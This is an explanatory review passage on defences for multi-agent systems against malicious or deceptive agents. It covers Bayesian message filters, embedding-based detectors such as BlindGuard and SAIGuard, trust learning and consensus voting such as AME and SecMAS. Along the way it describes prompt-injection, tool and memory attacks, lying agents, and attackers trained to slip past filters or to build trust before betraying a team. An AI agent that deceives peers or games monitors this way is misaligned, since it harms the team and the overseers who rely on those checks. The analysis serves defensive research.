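The receiver compares three explanations for each message. A true message should fit the other reports as the model predicts. A plausible lie describes a scene that could exist but is unrelated to the sender's surroundings. An implausible lie could contain any numbers. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a weight, as in this invented example.

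| Explanation | Probability before reading | Probability density of the message | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Plausible lie | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Implausible lie | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The weight is the truthful explanation's share of the total, 0.009 / 0.026, or 0.35. Had the message fitted the other reports well, with a density of 0.50 under the first explanation, the weight would have been 0.96. The full method considers all the neighbours at once, using combinations of explanations with up to a maximum number of liars, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the sender is truthful. As in ADMAC, the weight multiplies the message's influence on the receiver.

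This calculation uses no examples of lies. Mitchell and colleagues used honest data even to set the filter's sensitivity, adjusting it in their first experiment until honest agents received an average weight of 0.9.

In that experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be malicious, and the experiment covered four types. A faulty agent had no goal. A naive attacker knew how the team worked but not that it had a filter. A cautious attacker suspected a filter and kept its messages within the normal range. A fully informed attacker trained against the filter. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy.

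| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | as naive |
| Checks each message alone | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Checks messages together | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

The same attacker cut accuracy to 54.0% with the simpler filter but only to 73.5% with the full one. Its messages looked normal individually but didn't fit those of its neighbours. An attacker trained against the full filter did much more harm, though accuracy stayed well above the 50% that guessing would give.

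In the second experiment, six robots had to cover a map, and one sent false messages so that it could cover more of the map alone. After 58 steps, the time a perfect team would need, an honest team had covered about 71% of the map. Without the filter, a naive attacker cut this to 44.5% (a relative loss of 37%), about the same as moving at random. With the filter, the naive attacker cut it to 64.9%, and an attacker trained against the filter cut it to 56.5% (a relative loss of 21%).

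Much of that improvement came from the attacker having to choose milder messages. When Mitchell and colleagues switched the filter off but kept the fully informed attacker's messages the same, coverage was 52.6%. So about 8 of the 12 points between 44.5% and 56.5% came from the milder messages, and only 4 came from the filter reducing their weight. A better attacker might have done more damage, because manipulation was harder to learn under the training conditions than it would have been in the test.

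### Comparing agents with their group

Language-model agents have no positions on a map, so BlindGuard, Miao and colleagues' detector, compares each agent with the rest of the conversation. It joins the embedding of the agent's reply, the average embedding of its neighbours' replies and the average for the whole group into one list of numbers. A small network turns this into a new list that represents the agent.

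The network trains on conversations between honest agents. Since these contain no attacks, the designers pick some agents at random and corrupt their embeddings:

corrupted embedding = honest embedding + 0.8 × length of honest embedding × random direction

If the honest embedding has length 5, the corruption moves it 4 units. Because the embedding has hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to it, so the cosine similarity between the honest and corrupted embeddings is close to 0.78 every time.

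As in CP-Guard+, a contrastive loss then draws honest examples together and pushes the others away. For an agent and another with the same label, honest or corrupted, it adds

−log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + sum over agents with the other label of e^(s′/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity between the two agents, s′ is the first agent's similarity to one with the other label, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, suppose an honest agent has a similarity of 0.9 to another honest agent and 0.2 to the only corrupted one. The loss is 0.22. If both similarities were 0.9, it would be 0.69.

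BlindGuard adds no noise when it is in use. An agent's score is the negative of its average similarity to every agent in the group, including itself, and a higher score is more suspicious. If three honest agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to a malicious fourth, the malicious agent gets the highest score.

| Agent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest agent | −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 4 | −0.75 |
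| Malicious agent | −(1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 | −0.40 |

BlindGuard correctly ranks the malicious agent as the most suspicious. If three agents are malicious and one is honest, with the same similarities, the honest agent scores −0.40, the others score −0.75, and BlindGuard flags the honest one. With two of each, all four score −0.575.

### How much accuracy does it give up?

On prompt injection with CSQA questions, BlindGuard's AUC was between 74.67% and 85.78%, depending on the network. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, scored between 99.11% and 100%. Three older graph anomaly detectors, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM, scored between 38.22% and 57.33%. DOMINANT flags agents whose data it reconstructs poorly, while PREM and TAM flag agents that match their neighbours poorly.

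The next table averages AUC over the four networks for all six sets of attacks.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 99.7% | 78.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 98.9% | 85.2% | 60.2% | 45.3% | 55.6% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 98.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 61.2% | 55.2% |
| Tool attack | 99.6% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 61.4% |
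| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 99.7% | 82.7% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 95.1% | 74.7% | 37.9% | 67.0% | 54.8% |

Each detector flagged three of eight agents, so its AUC can be converted into the share of attackers it caught, as in the transfer test. BlindGuard's AUC of 78.9% means it caught about 74% of the attackers, while G-Safeguard caught nearly all.

Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard significantly outperforms the other unsupervised methods, which is true on four of the six sets. DOMINANT matched it on GSM8K, and both DOMINANT and PREM did slightly better on tool attacks. Tool attacks may make replies so unusual that a general-purpose detector is good enough.

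The loss of accuracy matters more when agents are easy to persuade. With agents built from Qwen3-8B in the random network, prompt injection succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard, the supervised detector, is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects only familiar attacks. BlindGuard does better on unfamiliar attacks, as in the transfer test.

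### Is random noise a good substitute for attacks?

BlindGuard's training contains no real attacks, but its noise is also a narrow family of anomalies. Every corrupted embedding is the same relative distance from an honest one, in a direction unrelated to language, whereas a real attacker's reply is text, usually about the question. The network could learn to recognise the noise, just as other detectors learn to recognise one attack tool.

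Miao and colleagues chose a contrastive loss over an ordinary classifier partly because, they argue, it makes the network form a tight cluster of honest agents instead of memorising the corruption. They answer the objection in an appendix, arguing that real attacks pull a reply away from what the group is discussing, which lowers its similarity to its context, and that training creates a margin around honest behaviour that such a reply will cross. They contrast their training with training on undirected random noise, which is puzzling because the published formula draws its directions at random. They concede that the margin may be too small for attacks designed to stay near honest replies.

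BlindGuard also tests the same similarity score on the original embeddings, with no trained network and therefore no noise. On CSQA questions, the average AUC was 69.8% for prompt injection and 72.6% for memory attacks, compared with 78.9% and 74.7% for the full system. Comparing each agent with its group therefore accounts for most of BlindGuard's performance, especially on memory attacks, and the detector depends less on realistic noise than its design suggests.

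Training with noise of the wrong strength can still make a detector worse. In the random network, the untrained score had an AUC of 77.8% on prompt injection. Training with noise at 0.8 times the embedding's length lowered it to 75.1%, and noise at ten times the length lowered it to 62.7%. Noise at 0.03 times the length lowered it to 52.4%, barely better than chance. Designers need a way to choose the strength without examples of attacks. Of the five strengths Miao and colleagues tried, 0.8 was the best on both attack sets. If they chose it for that reason, attack data influenced the detector.

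XG-Guard, the detector described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, makes its artificial anomalies from real text instead of noise. It summarises each conversation as the average of its agents' representations, which the paper calls the theme. In training, the detector learns to match honest agents to the theme of their own conversation and not to that of another conversation chosen at random. These mismatched pairs are also narrow, because they resemble an agent that has gone off topic, whereas an agent arguing for a wrong answer to the group's question is still on topic.

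Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows roughly how BlindGuard works. They gave malicious agents the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending a wrong answer. BlindGuard's AUC stayed about the same, between 76.0% and 83.6%. This is encouraging, but they tried only one set of instructions and don't report whether it moved the malicious agents' embeddings closer to those of honest agents. An attacker who could test many wordings against BlindGuard's score would be harder to stop.

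### Checking a message before anyone reads it

BlindGuard can act only after a compromised agent has replied. If the agent has already sent a password to a stranger, cutting its links won't recover the password. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each message before the recipient reads it. Several of BlindGuard's developers also worked on SAIGuard.

SAIGuard represents each agent as a vector that summarises its role, memory, tools and past exchanges. It adds the new message's embedding to the recipient's vector and runs a two-layer graph neural network, so the message affects the recipient, its neighbours and their neighbours. This simulates how the message might spread, with no need for a language model to generate text. A second network then reconstructs the resulting state of each agent and of the whole group. It was trained only on honest conversations,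 so it should reconstruct unfamiliar states badly.

The system flags a message if the error for the group or for any agent exceeds a threshold:

threshold = median error + 3 × 1.4826 × median distance from the median

The factor 1.4826 makes the last term comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose five honest runs have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The median is 1.2. The distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 3.8, and their median is 0.1, so the threshold is about 1.64. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 6.5, because the run with an error of 5.0 raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Most attacks might then pass.

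The multiplier of 3 is a common statistical convention, so the designers didn't need attacks to set it. Performance was most stable with multipliers between 2 and 4.

The table shows attack success rates for groups of eight agents under three attacks, averaged over four networks. In the last column, the attacker altered messages between honest agents.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack | Altered messages |
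|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

SAIGuard did best against every attack, with an average task accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for XG-Guard, the next best. But the comparison favours SAIGuard because of what happened after detection. When it caught an attack on an agent, the experimenters replaced the malicious prompt with a harmless one, and the agent went on to work honestly. The other systems cut off agents that the attack had already compromised, so even perfect detection would have left the group with three fewer useful agents.

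The memory results are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Miao and colleagues used the same source of memory attacks, the same language model and the same number of agents, but their attack success rate was at most 7% with G-Safeguard and 10% with BlindGuard. Shi and colleagues report about 40% with each. Their undefended rate was also about twice as high, so the tasks or the way of counting successes probably differed, but they don't explain the gap.

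In the memory-attack test, SAIGuard detected malicious messages with 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall. If three in eight messages were malicious, as the set-up suggests, it wrongly flagged about 1% of honest messages. At that rate, precision would fall to about 67% if only 2% of messages were malicious. With the simulation step removed, precision was still 95.2% and recall 96.7%, so SAIGuard could recognise most of the attacks without simulating their effects.

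SAIGuard's responses also require an honest party. If an attacker altered a message in transit, the system has the sender write it again, but a malicious sender can write another harmful message.

### Whose behaviour counts as normal?

Anomaly detectors need a standard of normal behaviour. BlindGuard and XG-Guard take it from the current conversation, so it can change with the subject. The XG-Guard paper argues that normal behaviour for an agent depends on context, and it explicitly assumes that most agents in a conversation are honest.

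An honest majority may not be enough to expose the attackers if the honest agents disagree. Suppose five honest agents approach a question differently, so the similarity between them is only 0.5, while the similarity between three malicious agents is 0.95 and the similarity across the two groups is 0.2. BlindGuard's formula gives each honest agent a score of −0.45 and each malicious one −0.49, and the higher score is the more suspicious. BlindGuard's training is meant to bring honest agents closer together, but it can't guarantee this for every question. Malicious agents may also resemble one another naturally. Xu and colleagues found that the activations of compromised agents clustered together, which they attribute to the agents influencing one another.

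Attackers can also convert honest agents. *PropGuard* (2026) mentions a defence that treats the original attackers and the agents they have converted as separate groups. In the Qwen3-8B test, the attack success rate without a defence rose from 41% after one round to 75% after three. The published percentages fit a rate defined as the share of the five honest agents that gave the wrong answer. If that is the definition, nearly seven of the eight agents, including the three attackers, were wrong by the end. A detector that compared each agent with the group at that point would flag the few that were still right.

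Mitchell and colleagues' filter has a similar weakness, because someone has to set the maximum number of liars it allows for. In a test with eight agents, three of them cautious attackers, accuracy was 70.7% with a limit of three liars and 53.6% with a limit of two. Overestimating the number of liars reduced accuracy much less. With one attacker, accuracy was 76.8% with a limit of one and 75.1% with a limit of three.

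AcMAS and SAIGuard do not need an honest majority because they compare agents with recordings of honest behaviour. These recordings can go out of date, as AcMAS's did in a new subject area. SAIGuard may then be prone to false alarms, because Shi and colleagues set its thresholds on its training conversations, and networks usually reconstruct familiar data better than new data.

Attackers could exploit automatic updates to the recordings. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS can form a new profile after each round from 70% of the old one and 30% of the average for agents it has just accepted. Xu and colleagues keep the old profile's share high to limit the effect of attackers that are wrongly accepted. But an attacker that stays just below the cut-off would still pull the profile towards itself, and could then move a little further from the original profile in the next round.

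False alarms also occur when nothing has changed, because honest agents differ from one another. Miao and colleagues examined BlindGuard's results on a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged honest agents that set out their calculations in an unusual way or added their own assumptions. It missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, such as whether the teacher's mood might matter.

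The harm from such errors depends on the task. When Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard without any attackers, accuracy on one set of CSQA questions was between 88.3% and 90.0%, compared with 90.0% without the detector. Those groups settled their answers by majority vote, so they could still answer correctly after losing several honest agents. The result is weak evidence about tasks that need every agent.

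## Can agents correct their trust during use, or rely on agreement instead?

Agents can correct their trust during use if they later get some sign of whether a peer was right, but a malicious peer can behave well until the others depend on it. Relying on agreement among peers needs no examples of attacks and can come with a mathematical guarantee. But it requires most peers to be honest, and the group may ignore a fact that only one peer knows.

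### Learning from reward whom to ignore

*Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) presents RLTC, a method in which agents learn by trial and reward which neighbours to ignore. In the main experiments, sixteen agents on a square grid must agree on the value 1. Some reliable agents start with 0 by mistake, and unreliable agents always send 0. At each step, a reliable agent picks its new value at random from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts. If it trusts four neighbours and one is unreliable, it has a one in five chance of copying that neighbour's 0.

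Every agent begins a 30-step episode trusting all its neighbours. At each step, it can switch its trust in one neighbour on or off. Its reward is +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the value 1, and −1 otherwise. Over 20,000 training episodes, it learns which switches lead to higher rewards.

The trained agents held the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone. This was also true when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance stayed similar on grids of up to 100 agents. But the agents were poor at telling reliable neighbours from unreliable ones, and often ignored reliable ones. The reward may be partly to blame. As printed, the rule never rewards an agent that has an unreliable neighbour, because that neighbour always holds 0. (The code may count only reliable neighbours.)

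RLTC also stops correcting trust once training ends. Each agent then follows a fixed policy whose only input is its current trust settings, so it could not notice if a reliable neighbour started sending 0. Agents could in principle keep learning during use, but the reward depends on knowing the right value, which real agents are trying to find out.

### Comparing what a peer says with what it does

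*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a check that works during use. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Each robot reports what it observes, and the receiver works out what it would do in the sender's place and compares that with what the sender does. If a robot reports unexplored ground to its left and then heads right, its action doesn't fit its message. The receiver tolerates an action it estimates to be only slightly worse than the best one.

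The method needs no examples of attacks and no training beyond the team's own. But the receiver has to see what the sender does, and the robots must share a policy or have access to one another's policies.

In the test, three cooperative robots covered a map alongside a self-interested one that had learned to send false messages. The theory-of-mind defence did about as well as a learned filter trained on the team's messages. Piazza and Behzadan then trained the cooperative robots further alongside the self-interested one, and this training changed the cooperative robots' messages. The filter became ineffective, while the theory-of-mind defence worked as well as before. This result is useful because retraining honest agents is a common way to break a detector. However, the filter was simpler than Mitchell and colleagues' Gaussian process filter, and Piazza and Behzadan only infer that the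 more complex filter would have the same problem.

The defence distrusted cooperative robots more often than it trusted the self-interested one. It would also misjudge an honest robot if an attacker on the radio link altered its report, because the robot's actions would no longer match the message. A lying robot can pass the check by acting out its lie, for example by going left after falsely reporting unexplored ground to its left. The self-interested robot had a reason to avoid this, because its goal was to cover new ground itself, but an attacker whose only goal is to harm the team would have no such reason.

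### Building trust from signed records

Agents that belong to different companies usually can't watch one another act. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which such agents base trust on records of past exchanges. Each agent signs its records, and after an exchange the requester rates how useful the help was. A requester contacts only peers it can reach, trusts enough and has not blacklisted. If an agent signs two conflicting records for the same place in its history, other agents can prove the conflict and may blacklist that agent.

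Signatures make it hard for an agent to rewrite its history, but they don't show that its answers were true. The requester has to judge that, and if it believes a plausible falsehood, it gives the attacker a good rating.

Wang and colleagues report that task scores fell by only 3.5% when 40% of the agents were malicious. But AEP also screens material before agents store or share it, so this result doesn't show how much the trust scores contributed.

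### An agent that waits

The attackers in the RLTC and theory-of-mind experiments misbehaved from the start, so neither study tested an agent that behaves well until the others trust it. Two studies described earlier came closer. In Kamvar and colleagues' file-sharing simulation, some malicious peers earned trust first. In Fan and colleagues' TodyComm experiments, agents turned malicious partway through a discussion, but TodyComm had also trained on betrayals of this kind.

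The theory-of-mind formula shows why waiting can help. Trust starts at 1. Each time the peer's action doesn't match its message, the receiver subtracts 3.7 times the fraction of the peer's actions so far that were mismatches. The table assumes that trust stays between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't specify.

| Consistent actions before the first betrayal | Betrayals needed to bring trust to zero |
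|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 |

The attacker with the longest good record gets the most chances to do damage. It can also regain trust quickly, because after each consistent action the formula adds 3.7 times the share of consistent actions. In the last row, a single consistent action would restore full trust.

Designers could count only recent actions, so that an attacker's old record offers it less protection. But an attacker could then rebuild its reputation faster, and an honest agent would lose more trust for an occasional mistake. An attacker at least can't build up a reputation with an estimator that has no memory, such as ADMAC's.

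*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves that some threats leave no evidence to learn from. In its setting, a central planner chooses actions for the whole team. An unknown but fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and can secretly replace its own actions. The planner sees only its plans, the rewards and the resulting states. It looks for plans that would still work if the compromised agents acted as harmfully as possible, and never tries to identify those agents.

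Suppose a team chooses between two routes each day and earns 1 if it gets through. A compromised robot can block one of the routes but doesn't for the first 1,000 days, so the team earns 1 every day whichever route it takes. The team therefore can't learn which route is vulnerable. However it chooses, it will take one of the routes on at least half of those days, on average, and that route could be the vulnerable one.

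The paper measures this with security regret. For each episode, it takes the best return that any plan could guarantee and subtracts the return that the chosen plan guaranteed. In the example, that is 1 for every day on the vulnerable route, so the total is 500 if the team takes it half the time. The paper's learning method has this limit on expected security regret:

security regret ≤ 114 × H² × S × √(A × K × Λ) + response gap

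H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. Λ grows with the logarithm of K. The response gap is how much more damage the attackers could have done than they did. In the example, it is the entire 500.

If the attackers always do their worst, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the upper bound on this regret. But the bound starts so high that, with ten steps, ten states and four joint actions, its first term takes about 84 billion episodes to fall below the maximum reward, which is the most the team could lose anyway. Actual regret could be much lower than the bound. The proof also assumes that the planner can solve a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly in every episode, and the paper doesn't show that this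 is possible in a reasonable time.

The theorem is about hidden actions, but similar reasoning applies to trust scores. If two agents have identical records and only one will later betray the team, no score based on those records can distinguish between them.

### Acting on what most messages support

An agent that can't identify the malicious peer can still limit that peer's influence. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) does this with AME, the consensus method in the ADMAC comparison. During training, with no attackers present, an agent learns to act on a small random subset of its messages. In use, it computes an action for every possible subset of that size, then takes the most common one, or the median if the action is a quantity such as speed.

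For quantities, the guarantee holds only if more than half of the subsets contain no malicious message. The table shows how many subsets contain none when an agent receives six messages.

| Messages per subset | Total subsets | Clean, one malicious message | Clean, two malicious messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| 2 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 6 (40%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |

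If one message is malicious, most subsets of one or two messages exclude it, but subsets of three are evenly split, which isn't enough. If two messages are malicious, only subsets of one are mostly clean. Larger subsets give the agent more information for each decision but are more likely to include a malicious message.

Suppose an agent uses subsets of one message each. The five honest messages suggest speeds of 40, 42, 45, 47 and 50, and a malicious message suggests 200. The average is about 71, but the median is 46. Because most of the subsets are clean, the median stays within the range of speeds they suggest, however extreme the malicious message is.

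When the agent chooses from a list, the winning action needs more votes than there are contaminated subsets. With six messages, one of them malicious, and subsets of two, five subsets are contaminated, so an action with six votes must have a vote from at least one clean subset. The agent can check this at every step. With subsets of three, it would need eleven votes, but only ten subsets are clean, so the attacker can always prevent the guarantee from applying.

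These proofs count subsets and assume nothing about how the attacker writes its messages. The guarantee therefore covers attack types nobody has seen, as long as the designers set a correct limit on the number of malicious messages and that limit is below half of all messages.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the action is good. If half of the clean subsets lead to steering left around an obstacle and half lead to steering right, the median may be straight ahead, toward the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action between two safe ones can occasionally be unsafe.

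Sun and colleagues tested AME, using subsets of two messages, on a food-gathering task with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. The attacks included one that learned to minimise the receiving agent's reward. With one or two malicious messages, AME earned about as much reward as it did without an attack. With three, which is more than its guarantee covers, it still did better than the alternatives. Teams trained against two learned attackers were no more robust than undefended teams, and under strong attacks both kinds of team sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. Sun and colleagues suggest that large changes to an unpredictable set of messages are too hard to adapt to.

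Checking every subset can take a lot of computation. An agent in a team of ten that uses subsets of two must compute 36 actions per step, while one in a team of thirty that uses subsets of five must compute 118,755. An agent can sample some of the subsets instead, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

### Choosing the answer closest to the others

Language-model agents write answers that are harder to average or count. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, which selects one answer from a group of agents that has worked on the same task. It embeds each answer and measures the similarity between every pair. With m agents, of which at most f are malicious, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score.

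In a group of ten with up to two malicious agents, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six nearest neighbours. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to two identical malicious answers, an honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and a malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0. But if the similarity between honest answers is only 0.6, they score 3.6 and the malicious answers score highest. BlindGuard has a similar weakness when honest agents disagree.

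SecMAS's guarantee therefore assumes that honest answers cluster around the right one. It states that, with a probability that depends on how tightly they cluster,

similarity of the chosen answer to the right one > 1 − C² × ε

where C = 1 + 2 × √[(m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)], and ε is how far an honest answer's similarity to the right one may fall below 1. With ten agents and two malicious, C² is about 10.2. If ε is 0.05, honest answers are at least 0.95 similar to the right one, but the guarantee for the chosen answer is only 0.49. If the system has to allow for four malicious agents, C² is 25 and the limit falls below zero.

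High similarity may not be enough either. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" could have similar embeddings, although confusing them could be dangerous. SecMAS therefore also has the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with malicious messages that resemble honest ones.

The experiments were more encouraging than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in one group of ten. The attack rewrote the malicious agents' answers over 15 rounds, using feedback from a copy of the system. It succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against other ways of combining answers, but almost never against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the selection rule and the honest agents' answers. SecMAS also did better than a system that removed suspicious answers with a trained prompt-injection detector and summarised the rest.

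This is a harder test than most detectors in this field have faced, because the attacker adapted to the defence. But SecMAS was configured for exactly two malicious agents, the true number. One language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also wrote the tasks and reference answers, helped design the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. It was also one of six models used to run the agents, so honest answers may have matched the reference answers unusually well.

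### When only one agent knows

Suppose six robots send messages to a seventh, and only one of the six has seen the seventh's food. There are 15 subsets of two messages, and that robot's message appears in 5 of them. A single malicious message would also appear in 5, so a rule that only counts votes can't block it while letting the honest one through.

The honest message can still win with five votes if the other ten subsets split theirs, for example four, three and three, but the guarantee requires six. So the agent can act on what one peer tells it only when a malicious peer could have misled it in the same way.

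In the ADMAC experiments, AME did badly when there was no attack, which Yu and colleagues attribute to this loss of information. But in Ma and colleagues' comparison, AME's average win rate without attacks was slightly higher than that of undefended teams. Teams in which several agents see the same things presumably lose less. The objection also matters less for SecMAS when all the agents in a group have the same information. But if only one has found a crucial document, SecMAS may reject its answer for being different.

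### Removing suspicious messages first

Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by removing messages that a detector flags and applying AME to the rest. In their example, an agent receives 29 messages, three of them malicious. For most subsets to be free of malicious messages, each can contain at most five messages. If the detector removes one malicious message, that limit rises to eight, so the agent loses less of the honest information.

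A mistake by the detector can undo the guarantee. If it removes an honest message and the agent still switches to subsets of eight, only 35% of the subsets are clean. A more cautious design would remove the flagged message but keep subsets of five. The clean share would then rise from 55% to 67% if the detector was right and fall to 54% if it was wrong. It would stay above half after three such mistakes and drop just below half after a fourth.

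The choice of detector matters too. Sun and colleagues' own detector computes the action each message would lead to on its own and flags messages whose actions are far from the median. In a test with two malicious agents and six honest ones, the malicious agents stood out clearly. But the only robot that has found the food would stand out too, so this detector has the same weakness as the vote. An estimator like ADMAC's, which compares a message with what the receiver has seen, could add evidence that the vote lacks. Its mistakes on new attacks would also do limited damage if the subsets stayed small.
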